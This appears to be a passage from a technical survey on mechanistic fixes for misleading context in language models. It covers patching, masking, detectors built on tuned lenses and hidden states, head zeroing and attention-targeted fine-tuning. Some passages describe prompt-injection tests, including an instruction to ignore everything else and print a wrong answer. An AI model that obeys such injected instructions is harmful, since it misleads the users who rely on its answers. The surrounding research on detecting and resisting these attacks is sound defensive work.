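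The last column of the recovery table shows results for an even broader repair, which Kukreja and colleagues call an oracle patch. At each generation step, they replaced the entire residual stream at the last position with the one from a run without the irrelevant text. They did this before layer 30 in three models and layer 26 in Qwen2.5-7B, when only about two layers remained. The residual stream at that depth nearly determines the next token, so a recovery of 97.6% is unsurprising and gives little evidence of where the interference arose. The patch is also not a practical alternative, since anyone who can run the model without the irrelevant text can use that run's answer.

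### Which text to block

The mask requires specifying which positions count as context, and it does not distinguish relevant content from irrelevant content. In the factual experiments, a prompt usually contained either a helpful sentence or an irrelevant one, but a search result often contains both.

Kukreja and colleagues put an irrelevant text and a helpful one before the same question. Blocking twenty intrusion heads from attending to any of the context lowered the right answer's probability in Llama, Mistral and Qwen. They also tried blocking only the irrelevant text, but this requires someone to mark where it begins and ends, and a user with that information could delete the text instead.

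*Retrieval Heads are Dynamic* (2026) uses a mask that hides the whole context by default while the model generates its answer, but leaves the question and the text generated so far visible. When a separate rule indicates that the model needs to look something up, the system unmasks a small window around each of the positions that the currently active retrieval heads attend to most. Irrelevant passages stay hidden unless a retrieval head attends to them, but a false passage on the right subject would probably get as much attention from these heads as a true one.

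### Detecting misleading prompts first

An ablation that runs only on misleading prompts would not affect clean ones. If the ablation normally lowers accuracy on clean prompts by 2 points, and a detector wrongly triggers it on a tenth of clean prompts, the average drop falls to about 0.2 points.

Early and late layers diverge under false labels, which suggested one kind of detector. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* tested it on Pythia-12B with nine multiple-choice tasks. In one of the two conditions compared, the prompt also instructed the model to ignore everything else and print a particular wrong answer. The tuned lens gave the log-probability of each answer option after every layer, and an outlier detector fitted only on normal prompts flagged unusual sequences of these values.

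The detector's AUROC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen manipulated prompt as more unusual than a randomly chosen normal one. Random guessing gives 0.5. The detector scored 0.98 or higher on five tasks, including SST-2 and QQP, but only 0.62 to 0.64 on the science questions of SciQ, even though the attack lowered accuracy there from 95.5% to 62.6%. It worked best where the attack did the most damage, pushing accuracy far below chance.

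Following the prediction through all layers may also be unnecessary. A simpler method, which measures how far the middle layer's hidden state lies from its normal range, did as well or better on most of the tasks. Its result is also available before the later heads run, whereas a detector that needs every layer can only trigger a second run.

Some newer detectors act even later. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) decodes intermediate states and checks whether words such as "fake", "injection" or "fraud" rank highly, but it also takes some features from the first 20 tokens of the response, so it partly monitors text the model has already produced. In *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026) trained 482 lenses for Llama-3.3-70B, covering attention, MLPs and the residual stream. In their case studies, which include prompt injection,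 the components that showed a behaviour most clearly were not always the best places to intervene. A good detector may therefore need to read from one place and trigger a change in another.

Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence for Attention Head Imbalance in Modality Conflict Hallucination*, built such a system for five models that process images and text. Their prompts asked about an object that was not in the picture, and a model failed if it accepted the false premise. They used path patching to identify heads that drive this error and heads that resist it. A classifier reads the average output of 40 resisting heads to detect a conflict, with an AUROC between 0.89 and 0.95. If it detects one, the system zeroes 30 to 64 driving heads. The table gives percentages.

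| Model | False premise accepted, intact | Always zeroed | Zeroed on detection | Accuracy without conflict, intact → on detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.8 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 78.2 → 77.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 30.5 | 25.9 | 26.4 | 74.7 → 74.6 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 44.4 | 22.4 | 26.2 | 71.9 → 70.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 69.0 | 42.9 | 46.8 | 73.5 → 68.8 |
| LLaVA-7B | 86.4 | 66.1 | 67.6 | 63.4 → 56.9 |

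Zeroing the heads only when a conflict was detected preserved most of the benefit of zeroing them. Accuracy on clean prompts still fell by 4.7 points in InternVL3-8B and 6.5 in LLaVA-7B. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the detector made mistakes or that the driving heads also serve other functions in these models. The losses are uncertain because another language model judged the answers, and with a different judge LLaVA-7B lost only 1.5 points. How much detection helps on clean prompts is unclear without the models' accuracy on those prompts when the heads are always zeroed.

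In these experiments the image is always right, so a detected conflict is enough reason to distrust the text. But when a retrieved passage contradicts the model's stored knowledge, either could be wrong, and detecting the conflict does not show which.

Zeroing is not the only response a detector can trigger. For a different problem, models that express confidence in wrong answers, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating Overconfidence Without Sacrificing Confidence*, trained a probe on the hidden state in layer 18 of Qwen3-4B and used it to rescale heads in layers 19 to 22 during the same run. Each head's output $z$ becomes

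$$z' = \bigl(1 + (g - 1)\,s\bigr)\, z ,$$

where $g$ is a learned factor for the head and $s$ is the probe's estimated probability of an error, set to zero if it is below 0.5. With $g = 0.2$ and $s = 0.9$, the head keeps 28% of its output, and with $s = 0$ it is unchanged. At the last position before the confidence rating, the intervention turned 82.2% of the unjustified "yes" ratings into "no", along with 10.8% of the justified ones. Nobody appears to have used this design against false demonstrations, but it shows that detection and a graded intervention can fit into one run.

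### Tuning where heads attend

A model could also keep all its heads and learn to direct their attention better. In *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning*, Cho, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained only the matrices that produce queries and keys. This changes where a head attends, but not how its value and output matrices turn what it reads into output.

Their training prompts have four demonstrations. Let $\alpha_i$ be a head's attention from the last position to label $i$, $I^+$ the labels that match the query's true label, and $I^-$ the others. For each head that pays enough attention to labels to count as an induction head, training minimises

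$$\mathcal{L} = A \sum_{i \in I^-} \alpha_i + B \sum_{i \in I^+} (1 - \alpha_i) ,$$

where $A$ and $B$ set the weight of the two terms. The first penalises attention to wrong labels and the second rewards attention to right ones. The model's final answer plays no part in the objective. After training, as *Mechanistic Fine-tuning for In-context Learning* describes, heads in the middle and later layers paid almost no attention to wrong labels and much more to right ones, partly at the expense of the first token and ordinary words.

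With 512 training examples per dataset, average accuracy over eight classification datasets rose from 66.6% to 80.2% in Llama-3 8B and from 75.3% to 79.6% in Qwen2.5 32B. On datasets they had not trained on, four models scored 2 to 10 points below the original model's average. Ordinary fine-tuning on the final answers caused larger losses, of 4 to 13 points.

Cho and colleagues ran one test that comes close to misleading demonstrations. No demonstration in the prompt had the query's label, so copying any label would produce a wrong answer. Tuning raised accuracy from 13.5% to 68.7%. The tuned model also did better with these demonstrations than without any (55.7%), so it must have used something in them other than the labels.

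The effect of tuning is harder to predict with permuted labels. In correctly labelled training prompts, the label that follows an input of the query's class also has the right meaning, so a head can satisfy the objective by matching either the input's class or the label's meaning. In the beet prompt, a head that has learned to match classes would attend even more to the "sport" after "tomato", making the model easier to mislead, whereas a head that has learned to match meanings would attend to the "plant/vegetable" after "horse" and promote the right answer, even though that demonstration is mislabelled.
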